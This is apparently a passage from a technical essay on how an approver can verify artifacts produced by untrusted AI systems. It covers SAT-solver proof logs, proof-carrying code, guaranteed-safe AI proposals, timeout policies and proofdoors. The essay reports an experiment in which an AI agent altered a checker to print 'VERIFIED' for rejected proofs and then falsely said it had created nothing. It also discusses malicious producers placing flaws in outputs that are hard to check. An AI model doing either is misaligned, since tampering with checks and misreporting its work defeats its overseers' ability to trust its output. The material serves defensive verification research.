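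In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes the present as an "Optiland" in which AI and other advances provide most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. If he is right, approvers should expect solvers to do very well on ordinary problems but still fail on problems that someone designed to be hard.

### Motive, knowledge and the job to be done

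The most common reply is that producers have no reason to choose hard instances. Impagliazzo himself doubted that real-life problems would be made hard merely to frustrate us. An AI system whose only goal is to produce working programs gains nothing from a formula that defeats the checker. This is a good reply to the claim that every AI system will behave like Grouse, but it depends on knowing the system's goals, and an approver may be running the check precisely because nobody knows them. Hard instances may also arise without any motive if training against a fixed checker moves outputs toward them.

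A producer may also not know the checker's code, which the procedure of Gutfreund and colleagues reads. An approver could keep the code secret or change it after the artifact arrives, but this gives limited protection. Gutfreund and colleagues report that Atserias found a version for small circuits that only queries the checker, without reading its code. They also describe a single source that defeats every fast checker some of the time, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. It picks a random program from a slowly growing list, runs it and outputs the result. For any given checker, the list eventually includes a program that produces formulas the checker gets wrong. The source needs slightly more than polynomial time, and its guaranteed success rate falls slowly as the formulas get larger.

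Keeping the checker secret protects against simple selection, because a producer that can't run the checker, or a good substitute for it, doesn't know which of its 1,000 artifacts would time out.

A producer that has to satisfy a narrow specification also has much less choice than the theorems assume. Grouse may set any problem he likes, but an approver who asked for a payroll program will not accept one that evaluates Φ. The theorems are about arbitrary formulas, and they don't show that a hard instance can be found among the programs that calculate wages correctly on the cases people try.

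The size of the reduction depends on the task. The producer can select among working drafts in any job that has many solutions, since every draft does what the approver asked. A useful program can also have a flaw that is hard to find, like the earlier program that fails only on the factors of one 600-digit number. A reader might wonder why the program contains that number. An approver that refuses whatever it can't check would reject the program without needing to know why, but one that treats the program's usefulness as evidence that it has no flaw would accept it.

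## The view that the approver can refuse what it cannot check

Even if a malicious producer can submit a program whose flaw no checker will find, it can't submit a valid proof that the program has no flaw, because no such proof exists. People who hold this view therefore want the approver to ask for a proof with each artifact, check the proof, and reject any artifact without a valid one.

This is an easier problem than the one in the coNP-hardness theorem, which is about a checker that classifies every artifact correctly. An approver who demands proofs needs only a procedure V that reads an artifact a and a purported proof π and has two properties:

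- If V accepts (a, π), then a has no flaw.
- V runs in time polynomial in the combined length of a and π.

Such procedures, such as a program that checks resolution refutations, exist whether or not P = NP. If NP ≠ coNP, some sound artifacts have no short proof, so the approver will have to refuse them. V still never accepts a flawed artifact.

A procedure that rejects everything also has both properties, so the view is useful only if producers can find proofs for enough of the artifacts people want.

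### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. Code runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the system, but a mistake there can damage everything else on the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that a kernel should accept machine code from anyone who attaches a proof that the code obeys the kernel's published safety policy. They called this *proof-carrying code*.

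In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with two words of memory for each user, a tag and a data word. Users may run code that reads their own entry, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not 0. Suppose a user submits code that reads the tag, stops if it is 0, and otherwise writes the data word. The kernel works backwards through the code to find out what has to be true for it to run safely:

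| Instruction, last to first | Condition for running safely from here |
|---|---|
| Write the data word | The data word is writable |
| Stop if the tag is 0 | If the tag is not 0, the data word is writable |
| Read the tag | The tag is readable and, if it is not 0, the data word is writable |

The condition in the bottom row follows directly from the kernel's policy, so its proof is short. If someone deletes the instruction that stops when the tag is 0, the condition becomes "the tag is readable and the data word is writable". The policy doesn't imply this, so no proof will pass. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that if someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the code is still safe. The kernel therefore doesn't need to verify who wrote the code.

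Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and needed checking only once. The filters then ran faster than those produced by the other safe methods in the comparison. A tool found all the proofs automatically, but they considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

They also suggested adding a run-time check to code that is safe but hard to prove safe. A programmer who is sure the tag is never 0, but can't prove it, can have the code test the tag anyway. This slows the code slightly but makes the proof easy.

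### From kernels to AI systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extended proof-carrying code to AI systems that nobody understands or trusts. The AI would write both the program and the proof. People, with AI assistance, would still be responsible for the specification. Hardware would not run any program without a valid proof. The paper's main argument is that even the most intelligent system can't prove a falsehood, so the approver doesn't need to know whether the producer is honest.

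Necula's kernel only had to protect a computer's memory. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the outside world. They propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows that the AI system or its output meets the specification in that model. The system can affect the world only through outputs that the verifier has approved.

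They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to understand. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Level 9 is a formal proof that only a machine can follow, which they consider sufficient because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. They also accept some guarantees weaker than a proof, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

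Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who largely left formal verification for randomised testing because he couldn't make proofs scale, now thinks AI may make it possible to find all these proofs. He quotes the line "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" from a funding call by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. If a language model proposes a wrong proof, some time is wasted, but the proof checker rejects it.

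Donaldson is less hopeful about fully automatic checking, since a clever language model can't shrink a system's set of possible states. But he suspects that producing a proof is more like writing software than solving an NP-hard problem. If so, a producer that had a good reason for its program's design can often turn that reason into a proof, while the approver would have to work out the reason from the finished program.

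### How a solver proves its answer

SAT solvers already produce proofs in this way. A CDCL solver can write down each clause as it learns it, and another program can check the list. The solver's run on seven clauses, described above, learned two clauses before it reached the final contradiction, so its log has three lines. To check a line, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and follows the forced values until some clause fails:

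| Logged clause | Assumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 8: (¬p ∨ ¬r) | p = 1, r = 1 | 1 forces u = 1, 2 forces v = 1, 3 fails |
| 9: (r) | r = 0 | 4 forces u = 1, 5 forces v = 1, 3 fails |
| 10: empty | None | 9 forces r = 1, 8 forces p = 0, 6 forces u = 1, 2 forces v = 1, 3 fails |

A log in the DRAT format contains the clauses in the left-hand column and records which old clauses the solver deleted. The checker has to work out the right-hand column. The newer LRAT format also lists the numbers of the clauses to use, in order, so the checker doesn't have to search. Both formats allow some clauses that don't follow from the formula, provided that adding them can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so a contradiction still shows that the original formula was unsatisfiable.

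A checker that doesn't search can be small enough for people to prove it correct. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, described a checker with a machine-checked proof of its soundness. It was almost as fast as the usual unproved checker for DRAT, and sometimes faster. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof can now take less time than the solver CaDiCaL needed to find it.

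### Checkers written by AI agents

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) reported that AI agents could also build the checkers. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of definitions and proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust code, all without human review. A human reviewed only the specifications, about 2,500 lines in Isabelle and a matching set for the Rust code. For most proof formats, the agents built two checkers with separate soundness proofs, so a false proof would have to pass both.

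The LRAT checkers accepted all 206 proofs in a test set, including one of 4.6 gigabytes. On a single processor core, the Rust version was as fast as the fastest unverified checker in the comparison. Philipp did not guarantee that the checkers would accept every correct proof. If they reject a correct proof, the approver loses a usable answer but doesn't accept a false one.

Testing also showed that several established tools could accept false claims. For example, the widely used checker drat-trim accepted a one-line "proof" that the satisfiable formula (x₈) ∧ (¬x₁₀) was unsatisfiable. Someone had written the 10 as 010, which drat-trim read as octal for 8, so it checked (x₈) ∧ (¬x₈) instead. An approver who relied on drat-trim could have approved a flawed artifact even on an easy instance, with no timeout.

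Another tool, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, so it produced a valid proof refuting a formula that the user had not asked about. A checker must therefore read the original question itself, just as Necula's kernel computes the safety condition from the code it has received.

Philipp then attacked the system with planted defects. The checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools meant to keep the agents honest had six gaps. One AI agent had changed the function that prints the verdict so that a hidden setting made it print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof. The agent reported that it had created nothing. The altered program passed formal verification because the proof didn't cover the printed text. Philipp closed the known gaps but warned that the tools still ran under the agents' user account, so an agent might find a way to disable them.

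### What to do with a timeout

Suppose an approver receives 1,000 artifacts, of which 50 are flawed. A sound checker settles 900 and times out on 100. The approver accepts the artifacts the checker proved correct and rejects those it found flawed, but still needs a rule for the 100 timeouts.

The approver could approve all 100 timeouts, reject them all, or escalate them to an expert. Suppose the expert correctly judges four out of five sound artifacts and four out of five flawed ones. If flaws are as common among the timeouts as elsewhere, 5 of the 100 are flawed. If most flawed artifacts are among the timeouts, 40 of the 100 might be flawed.

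| Rule for timeouts | Flawed approved, if 5 are flawed | Sound rejected, if 5 are flawed | Flawed approved, if 40 are flawed | Sound rejected, if 40 are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 5 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Reject | 0 | 95 | 0 | 60 |
| Escalate | 1 | 19 | 8 | 12 |

Rejecting the timeouts keeps out every flawed artifact in both cases, so the approver doesn't need to know which case applies. This is valuable because the other results can make the producer look more reliable when its timeouts are more dangerous to approve. When 5 of the timeouts are flawed, the checker finds 45 flaws in the 900 artifacts it settles, or 5%. When 40 are flawed, it finds only 10, or about 1%, and an approver who assumed that the timeouts were like the rest would expect about one flawed artifact among them.

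Outputs whose checks time out probably contain more than their share of flaws. Beame remarks that correct systems are usually easy to verify, and a malicious producer would try to put its flaws in outputs that are hard to check.

The best rule depends on how harmful the two mistakes are relative to each other. Suppose approving a flawed artifact does k times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, and ignore the expert's time. If 5 of the artifacts that timed out are flawed, approving all the timeouts is best when k is below about 5, escalating them is best from there up to 76, and rejecting them is best above that. If 40 are flawed, rejecting is already best once k exceeds 6. k may be small for a payroll report that someone will read before any money moves, but it could easily be in the thousands for software that controls a power station.

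The approver can also escalate without relying on anyone's judgement, by running the checker for longer or asking the producer for a proof or a simpler design. If the approver accepts only artifacts that come with a proof, it still approves no flawed ones. Sending the artifact back may work better than running the checker for longer, since 800 processor cores solved hardly any more problems than 32 in the 2026 SAT Competition.

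When the approver rejects every artifact whose check times out, harder instances only make the process less useful. If the checker timed out on 600 of the 1,000 artifacts instead of 100, and flaws were spread evenly, the approver would reject 570 sound artifacts but still approve no flawed ones. A malicious producer that learned to make every artifact hard to check would get nothing approved. It could waste the approver's time, but that is a much smaller problem than a hidden flaw.

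### What refusing costs

An approver that refuses what it cannot check may lose the sound artifacts people most want. Proofs about large programs have taken an enormous amount of work. Donaldson cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. Those figures predate AI systems that could write long proofs, so they are a poor guide to future effort. But a rule that required such proofs in the past would have excluded nearly all software.

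Automatic verifiers can time out on a program they passed before, after someone renames a variable or reorders some statements without changing the program's meaning. Amazon's cloud division used such a verifier for the software that decides who may access what, and Donaldson cites its engineers' report that unstable proofs delayed deployments.

Delays like this create pressure to waive the rule. Someone who approves urgent artifacts when the check times out is following the "approve" row of the table for those artifacts, even if the official policy is to refuse them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people have an incentive to skip costly safety measures, but they expect the cost per system to fall once good specifications and verification methods exist, because developers can reuse them. Tegmark would make the rule compulsory. He argued in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general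 intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is.

Refusal must also be safe, and sometimes it isn't. You can't just switch off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway because its latest plan has no proof. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In other cases, refusing an unproved program means continuing to run an older unproved one. Rejecting an urgent security update, for example, leaves a known vulnerability open.

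The software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds raised a broader objection about usefulness in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large to verify, and he doubts that conventional software can match machine learning at what it does best. Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept the first point. They expect neural networks to help discover and write verified programs, but not usually to be the programs that run. This does not answer his doubt about conventional software for tasks that only neural networks do well, where the rule would mean giving up the task or accepting a weaker guarantee.

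### The specification gap

A proof establishes only that a program meets its specification. The specification for the two reviewers' voting function requires it to return 1 whenever both vote yes. A function that ignores its inputs and always returns 1 meets that specification, and proving this takes one step. But that function would also approve every request that both reviewers rejected.

This function is easier to verify than the correct one, so the gap is particularly worrying under a rule that rewards checkable artifacts. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same danger as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A specification that captures what people want in ordinary cases may fail when a capable system searches for the easiest way to satisfy it.

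For some tasks, such as sorting a list or matching a trusted circuit, people can write a specification that leaves little room for this. Advice from a chatbot is much harder to specify. Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the most serious AI threats are all hard to specify because they involve complex interactions with the physical world. Proofs apply to symbols, and someone still has to show that the symbols describe the world accurately.

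He gave the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain internal errors would not make its software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed. He cited an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the program would not reduce the other 80%.

Dickson mainly criticized the proposal that machines for making DNA should require a proof of safety. In his view, predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality.

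One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. They had suggested machines that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but doesn't require simulating bodies. The reply is fair for that example, but their paper also describes a system that would verify whether an arbitrary sequence's risk of harmful uses stayed below a set limit, and Dickson's objection fully applies to that system.

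In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answered that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He wanted to start with infrastructure such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. Another participant agreed that a program could carry a proof that it never ran two motors in opposite directions at once, but saw no way to specify that a program would never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. Designing a program for verification makes it easier to prove how the program behaves, but doesn't identify everything it might harm.

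Dalrymple and colleagues address doubts about the world model by including the uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A plan that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again, which also makes each check easier. Renewing the approval doesn't restore the lost probability unless the later check uses new information about the world.

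The gap exists even for a program as simple as a proof checker. Philipp's specification for the LRAT checkers requires that the formula be unsatisfiable whenever they accept a proof. A checker that secretly copied every formula to an outsider could meet this requirement, and so could one that rejected all proofs from a particular company. Philipp concluded that only a careful review of the specification could rule out such programs.

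## What separates easy industrial instances from hard ones

Solvers can handle most of the industrial formulas people give them, but nobody can yet explain in general why. If human designs are easy to check because of a property we can measure, an approver can look for the same property in an AI system's designs. A high success rate on human designs alone gives much less reason to expect that solvers will also succeed on the AI system's designs.

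A good explanation would identify a property that easy formulas have and hard ones lack, and that guarantees short proofs or fast checks. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 25 years of proposals had not produced a property that met both requirements for a large share of industrial formulas.

### Treewidth and backdoors

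We define a formula's *treewidth* using a graph that has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear together in a clause. We remove the variables one at a time, joining all of a variable's remaining neighbours to one another before we remove it. The width of a removal order is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when we remove it, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any order.

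Each time you remove a variable, you record in a table, for every assignment to its neighbours, whether some value of the variable works. With w neighbours the table has 2^w entries, so the whole computation for n variables takes time roughly proportional to n × 2^w. A formula whose thousand variables form a chain, each sharing clauses only with the next, has treewidth 1 and is trivial to solve. When every variable shares a clause with every other, the treewidth is n − 1 and the method is no better than trying every assignment.

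Low treewidth guarantees an easy formula, but many industrial formulas are easy without it. In *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks*, Mateescu (2011) calculated upper and lower bounds on the treewidth of 287 formulas from the 2009 SAT Competition, because exact values were infeasible to compute. The winning solver failed to solve some formulas with provably lower treewidth than others it solved.

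Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) proposed in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* that setting a few variables can make the rest of a formula easy to solve. A set of variables is a *strong backdoor* if propagation settles the rest of the formula whatever values they take. If the set has b variables, there are at most 2^b cases to try.

The variable u alone is a strong backdoor for the five-variable formula that illustrated CDCL. If u = 1, the clause (¬u ∨ ¬v) forces v = 0, then (r ∨ v) forces r = 1, and (¬r ∨ ¬u ∨ v) fails. If u = 0, the clauses (r ∨ u) and (p ∨ u) force r = 1 and p = 1, and (¬p ∨ ¬r ∨ u) fails. The solver ran into three conflicts because it started by guessing p, q and r, but it would have run into only two if it had started with u.

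Williams and colleagues found backdoors in real-world problems, but later measurements made them look less promising as an explanation for why industrial instances are easy. A *weak backdoor* is a set of variables with at least one assignment that leads propagation to a solution. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) reports that weak backdoors in industrial formulas averaged about 3% of the variables. But an unsatisfiable formula has no solution and therefore no weak backdoor, so weak backdoors can't explain why solvers quickly prove designs sound.

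Zulkoski and colleagues considered it infeasible to find a useful limit on the size of strong backdoors. They instead defined a less restrictive kind, which lets the solver learn clauses and restart while it guesses only backdoor variables. The backdoors they found contained, on average, 35% of the variables in industrial formulas. In a formula with 10,000 variables, that leaves up to 2^3500 combinations, too many to explain a fast run. Smaller backdoors may exist, but even a known backdoor can be hard to use. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) proves, under a weak assumption, that some formulas have backdoors that are easy to find but hard to assign values to.

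### Community structure

Engineers usually build large systems from parts that have few connections with one another, and the formulas for those systems may inherit this structure. *Modularity* measures how strongly a formula's variables cluster into such groups. For any division of the variables into groups, we take the fraction of all connections that lie inside each group, subtract the fraction expected by chance, and add up the results. The formula's modularity is the highest total that any division gives. A formula made of c equal groups with no connections between them has a modularity of at least c × (1/c − 1/c²) = 1 − 1/c, so ten such groups give at least 0.9. Zulkoski and colleagues found an average of 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones.

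Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) showed in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that a highly modular formula can still be hard. We can take any formula, however hard, and add a new variable x and a clause (x ∨ y ∨ z) for every pair of old variables y and z. Setting x = 1 satisfies all the new clauses, so the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is. If we then combine 100 copies of the new formula, each with its own variables, the result has a modularity of at least 0.99 and is as hard to settle as the original.

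Such a formula would not arise by accident, but Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas in which most clauses use variables from only one community. If the number of communities grows more slowly than n^(1/10), where n is the number of variables, the unsatisfiable formulas almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. This is a severe restriction, since n^(1/10) is only about 4 for a million variables, but their experiments suggested that the formulas remain hard with many more communities.

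A large community can contain a hard formula, and so can the connections between communities. Li and colleagues tried to exclude both cases by repeatedly splitting communities into smaller ones until no further split improved the modularity. They then measured features of the resulting hierarchy, such as the size of the smallest communities and the number of connections between communities at each level. These features accounted for 83% of the variation in solving time across several kinds of formula, and 74% for verification formulas alone. Both figures exclude formulas that timed out, which are the ones an approver most needs to understand.

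The theory is also incomplete. Expansion makes random formulas hard to refute, and Li and colleagues proved that formulas with sufficiently few connections between communities have no large expanding parts. But these formulas can still contain smaller expanding parts, and some formulas with a good hierarchy need refutations whose length grows faster than any polynomial in the formula's size. Solving time can also jump, as it did from 5 seconds to more than 5,000 when the researchers enlarged the smallest communities in artificial formulas from 15 to 20 variables.

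Zulkoski and colleagues tested the older measures on industrial formulas from past competitions. Each measure in the table includes the formula's size, and each percentage is the share of variation in the logarithm of solving time that a statistical model accounted for.

| Measure | Variation accounted for | Formulas measured |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 3% | 1,237 |
| Weak backdoors | 4% | 299 |
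| Treewidth | 5% | 1,180 |
| Community structure | 6% | 982 |
| Backdoors with learning and restarts | 14% | 420 |

The rows cover different formulas, so small differences between them mean little. The best combination of five features accounted for 29%, but size alone accounted for 84% on nearly 5,000 formulas from a single program-testing tool. A simple pattern can be strong in formulas from one source and almost disappear when sources are mixed.

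### Growth within one benchmark

A measure might fail on a mixture of instances from different sources because the sources differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by studying how solving time grows as a single design is unrolled to greater depths. Each of the 766 families described earlier is one hardware problem unrolled to depths up to K = 100.

To time plain CDCL, they ran the solver CaDiCaL with its simplification techniques and its deletion of learned clauses switched off. For each family, they increased K until the formula became satisfiable or the solver ran out of time. They smoothed out dips by replacing each solving time with the longest one up to that K, then fitted a linear, a polynomial and an exponential curve. They labelled each family by the curve that fit best, giving the linear curve a small bonus because a polynomial can fit better just by matching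 noise. They then repeated the study with the older search method, which does not learn clauses.

| Growth in solving time | Families, with clause learning | Families, without clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

Clause learning roughly doubles the number of linear families, so it is part of why practical instances are easy. The table probably understates its benefit. A family is unclassified if the solver produced fewer than five data points before running out of time, so many of the 72 extra unclassified families may be ones the older method could barely solve. The result doesn't depend much on how the solver manages its memory, since 730 of the 766 labels stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues switched clause deletion back on.

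The 148 exponential families are evidence against the claim that real designs are easy. They come from the same benchmark suite as the linear ones, and the same tool translated them into formulas. An approver who checks to depth 200 instead of depth 100 needs roughly twice as much time for a linear family, but about a thousand times as much for an exponential family if its time doubles every ten steps.

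None of the older measures separated the linear families from the exponential ones. Clause density was similar in both groups, and modularity was high in both. Treewidth can't separate them either. In an unrolled design, each moment shares variables only with the moments next to it, so a method that works through the moments in order would take time proportional to K for every family. (The tables could still be impossibly large for a big circuit, but their size wouldn't depend on K.)

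The labels are only curve fits over a limited range of depths. A family that looks linear up to depth 100 could become exponential at greater depths, and some exponential labels are based on short sequences because the solver soon ran out of time.

### Interpolants and proofdoors

Treewidth and modularity describe which variables appear together, but not what the clauses imply. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) proposed a measure of how much information a solver has to keep as it works through a formula.

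The three-bit counter from earlier starts at 0 and adds one at each step. Suppose we want to prove that it can't be at 7 after six steps. Let A be the clauses for the starting state and the first three steps, and B the clauses for the last three steps and the final value of 7. A and B share only the variables b₂, b₁ and b₀, which are the three bits of the counter after step three.

An *interpolant* for A and B is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables they share. "The counter is at 3" is an interpolant, and it takes three clauses, (¬b₂), (b₁) and (b₀). It is the *strongest* one because it implies everything A implies about the shared bits. "The counter is not at 4" is the *weakest*, because 4 is the only value from which the counter could reach 7 in three more steps. It takes one clause, (¬b₂ ∨ b₁ ∨ b₀). Once a solver has derived either interpolant, it no longer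 needs the details of how the counter got there.

A *proofdoor* repeats this along the whole formula, which is split into chunks A₁, A₂, …, A_k. The first interpolant, I₁, summarises A₁. Each later interpolant I_j follows from I_{j−1} and A_j, and contradicts the remaining chunks. For the counter, each chunk could be one step, and the interpolants would be "the counter is at 1", "the counter is at 2" and so on.

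Every unsatisfiable formula has a proofdoor of some kind, since you can leave it in one piece. What matters is whether it has a small one. Singh and colleagues describe the size of a proofdoor with four numbers:

- c is the largest number of clauses in any interpolant.
- w is the largest *pathwidth* of any chunk. Pathwidth is similar to treewidth, but measures how close the chunk is to a line instead of a tree.
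- s is the largest number of clauses from one interpolant that you need to derive any single clause of the next. The last interpolant may also have at most s clauses.
- k is the number of chunks.

They proved that a formula with n variables and such a proofdoor has a resolution refutation of size

O(n 3^(w+s) k c).

To see why, suppose one clause C of the interpolant I_j is false. Then the chunk A_j, together with at most s clauses of I_{j−1}, is contradictory. Adding s clauses to a chunk raises its pathwidth by at most s, and any contradictory formula of pathwidth w + s has a refutation of size O(n 3^(w+s)). Dropping the assumption that C is false turns this refutation into a derivation of C. There are at most c such clauses for each of the k chunks, which gives the factors c and k. The last interpolant and the last chunk then produce the contradiction in the same way.

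So a proof can stay short even for a very large design, as long as each part is simple and needs little information from the part before. Doubling the number of chunks doubles the bound, while adding one to w or s triples it. A proofdoor is *small* if c and k grow at most in proportion to n, and w and s grow at most in proportion to log n. For example, if w + s = log₂ n, the factor 3^(w+s) is about n^1.58 and the bound is about n^4.58, which is polynomial.

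Singh and colleagues found small proofdoors for the realistic task of proving that a floating-point adder gives the same result for a + b and b + a when both numbers are positive and in standard form. The formula contains two copies of the adder and has large pathwidth. But you can work through both copies together, a few gates at a time, and the interpolants only have to encode that corresponding wires carry the same value.

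The choice of cuts matters a great deal. For a formula that compares x × y with y × x, a cut that separates one whole multiplier from everything else can require an interpolant with at least 2^n clauses, where n is the number of bits in each input. With 64-bit inputs, that is about 10^19 clauses. Cutting across both multipliers instead gives the same formula a small proofdoor.

### Whether solvers use small proofdoors

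The theorem guarantees a short proof, but a solver still has to find it. Singh and colleagues also proved that an idealised CDCL solver can refute, in polynomial time, any formula with a small proofdoor. This solver restarts after every conflict, never deletes a learned clause and always makes the right guesses.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested real solvers on their hardware families. A solver rarely learns the exact clauses of an interpolant, so they checked whether it had *absorbed* them. A solver has absorbed a clause if, whenever all but one of the clause's literals are false, propagation makes the last one true or reaches a contradiction. In practice, the solver then behaves as if it had learned the clause. If it absorbs the interpolants in order as its proof proceeds, it is probably working through the design step by step.

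They computed the strongest interpolants where they could, and also an intermediate kind that an existing tool extracts from a refutation.

| Interpolants and families | Absorbed in order | Not fully in order | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest, 60 linear families | 41 | 7 | 12 |
| Strongest, 28 exponential families | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| Intermediate, 242 linear families | 102 | 31 | 109 |
| Intermediate, 71 exponential families | 7 | 11 | 53 |

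Timeouts make the results for the strongest interpolants hard to interpret. Only four exponential families finished, and three of them showed the same pattern as the linear ones. The intermediate interpolants give a better comparison. The solver absorbed them in order in 77% of the linear families that finished and 39% of the exponential families that finished.

Interpolant size separates the groups more clearly. In many linear families, the strongest interpolants stayed below a constant size however far the design was unrolled, while in most of the exponential families they grew exponentially. But Zhang and colleagues could compute these interpolants for only 60 of the 333 linear families and 28 of the 148 exponential ones, and didn't study the polynomial families.

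In one family, 6s54, solving time grows linearly at even depths and exponentially at odd depths, and the size of the proofdoors follows the same pattern. The design and the translation are the same at every depth, so neither can explain the difference on its own. Nobody has explained why odd depths are harder. An engineer who tested the design only at depths 10, 20 and 30 would not see the exponential growth.

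Proofdoor size and solving time might also match simply because interpolants are hard to compute when a formula is hard. Zhang and colleagues argue that large proofdoors probably cause both the long solving times and the difficulty of computing interpolants. They can't rule out small proofdoors in the exponential families, because a formula can have a vast number of interpolants and they sampled only the strongest, the weakest and one in between. Singh and colleagues proved that deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is NP-hard, even when the cuts are given.

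### Shuffling a formula without changing its meaning

If solvers depend on finding a good order for working through a design, hiding that order should slow them down. Zhang and colleagues tested this by shuffling formulas from the linear families. They randomly reordered the clauses and the literals within them, and occasionally swapped a variable with its negation throughout the formula. These changes don't affect whether a formula is satisfiable or the length of its shortest refutation, but solving time rose by 738% on average.

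Proofdoors could be computed at three or more depths for 184 of the shuffled families. They still grew linearly in about 28% of these families and exponentially in another 28%, while the rest fitted neither pattern well. Small proofdoors must still exist wherever they existed before, so the shuffling made them harder to find. *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* (Biere and Heule, 2019) suggests one reason for such slowdowns. Solvers often make their first guesses in the order the variables appear in the file, and that order tends to follow the structure of the original problem.

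The 738% figure probably overstates the danger for an approver with a complete modern solver, because Zhang and colleagues had switched off several of the techniques such a solver uses. Biere and Heule ran seven full solvers on the 350 problems from the 2017 SAT Competition and on 19 scrambled versions of each. The best solver settled 208 of the originals and averaged about 204 across all 20 versions. CaDiCaL, the most sensitive to scrambling, went from 180 to an average of 175. Some scrambles helped, and one let a solver settle ten more problems.

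The two results are compatible, since a formula can take eight times as long and still finish before the deadline. A change nobody would notice in the design can therefore use up most of an approver's safety margin without causing a timeout. The approver can limit this risk by controlling the translation from artifact to formula and keeping the variables in an order that follows the design.

### Artifacts from a new kind of producer

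Proofdoors are the best explanation so far because they come with a theorem and roughly match what solvers do on real hardware. On this explanation, practical instances are easy when a design lets a solver move from part to part with a short summary of what came before. Human engineers have a reason to build such designs, since they also have to understand them one part at a time. An AI system may copy this habit from human work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, and a system that optimises for speed or size might find designs whose parts depend on one another in more complicated ways.

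An approver has no general way to determine whether a producer's instances will be easy or hard by inspecting the producer, though particular producers may be easy to analyse. Singh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program that generates unsatisfiable formulas, whether those formulas have polynomial-size resolution refutations. Their proof uses a generator that simulates another program for t steps, then outputs a trivial contradiction if the program is still running and a pigeonhole formula if it has halted. The formulas have polynomial-size refutations exactly when the program runs forever, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

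Repeating the scaling study on the new producer's own artifacts would be more practical. If checking time grows slowly as the approver increases the number of steps, that is direct evidence about those designs and doesn't depend on their similarity to human ones. The approver should test every step count in a range, because 6s54 would have looked easy to anyone who tried only even numbers. A good result for one design is weak evidence about the next, given how differently the 766 families behaved.

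The approver could also ask the producer for the interpolants. Finding a small proofdoor is hard, but once the producer submits one, the approver can split the check into separate pieces. The approver only has to confirm that each interpolant follows from the previous one and a single chunk, and that the last one contradicts what remains. If the producer also lists which earlier clauses each new clause needs, and w and s are small, each check is fast. As with proof-carrying code, the approver wouldn't have to trust the producer. A design without a small proofdoor would need another kind of proof.

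## Whether small random changes remove the hardness

In the hardware family 6s54, adding a single step could turn an easy formula into a hard one. If hardness is usually this fragile, most small random changes to a hard instance should make it easy, and an approver would meet hard instances only by chance. *Smoothed analysis* can test this idea mathematically. An adversary picks any input, a random process adds a little noise, and we average the algorithm's running time over the noise.

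If the algorithm takes T(x) steps on input x, its smoothed running time for size n and noise level σ is

max over inputs x of size n of E[T(x + σ‖x‖g)].

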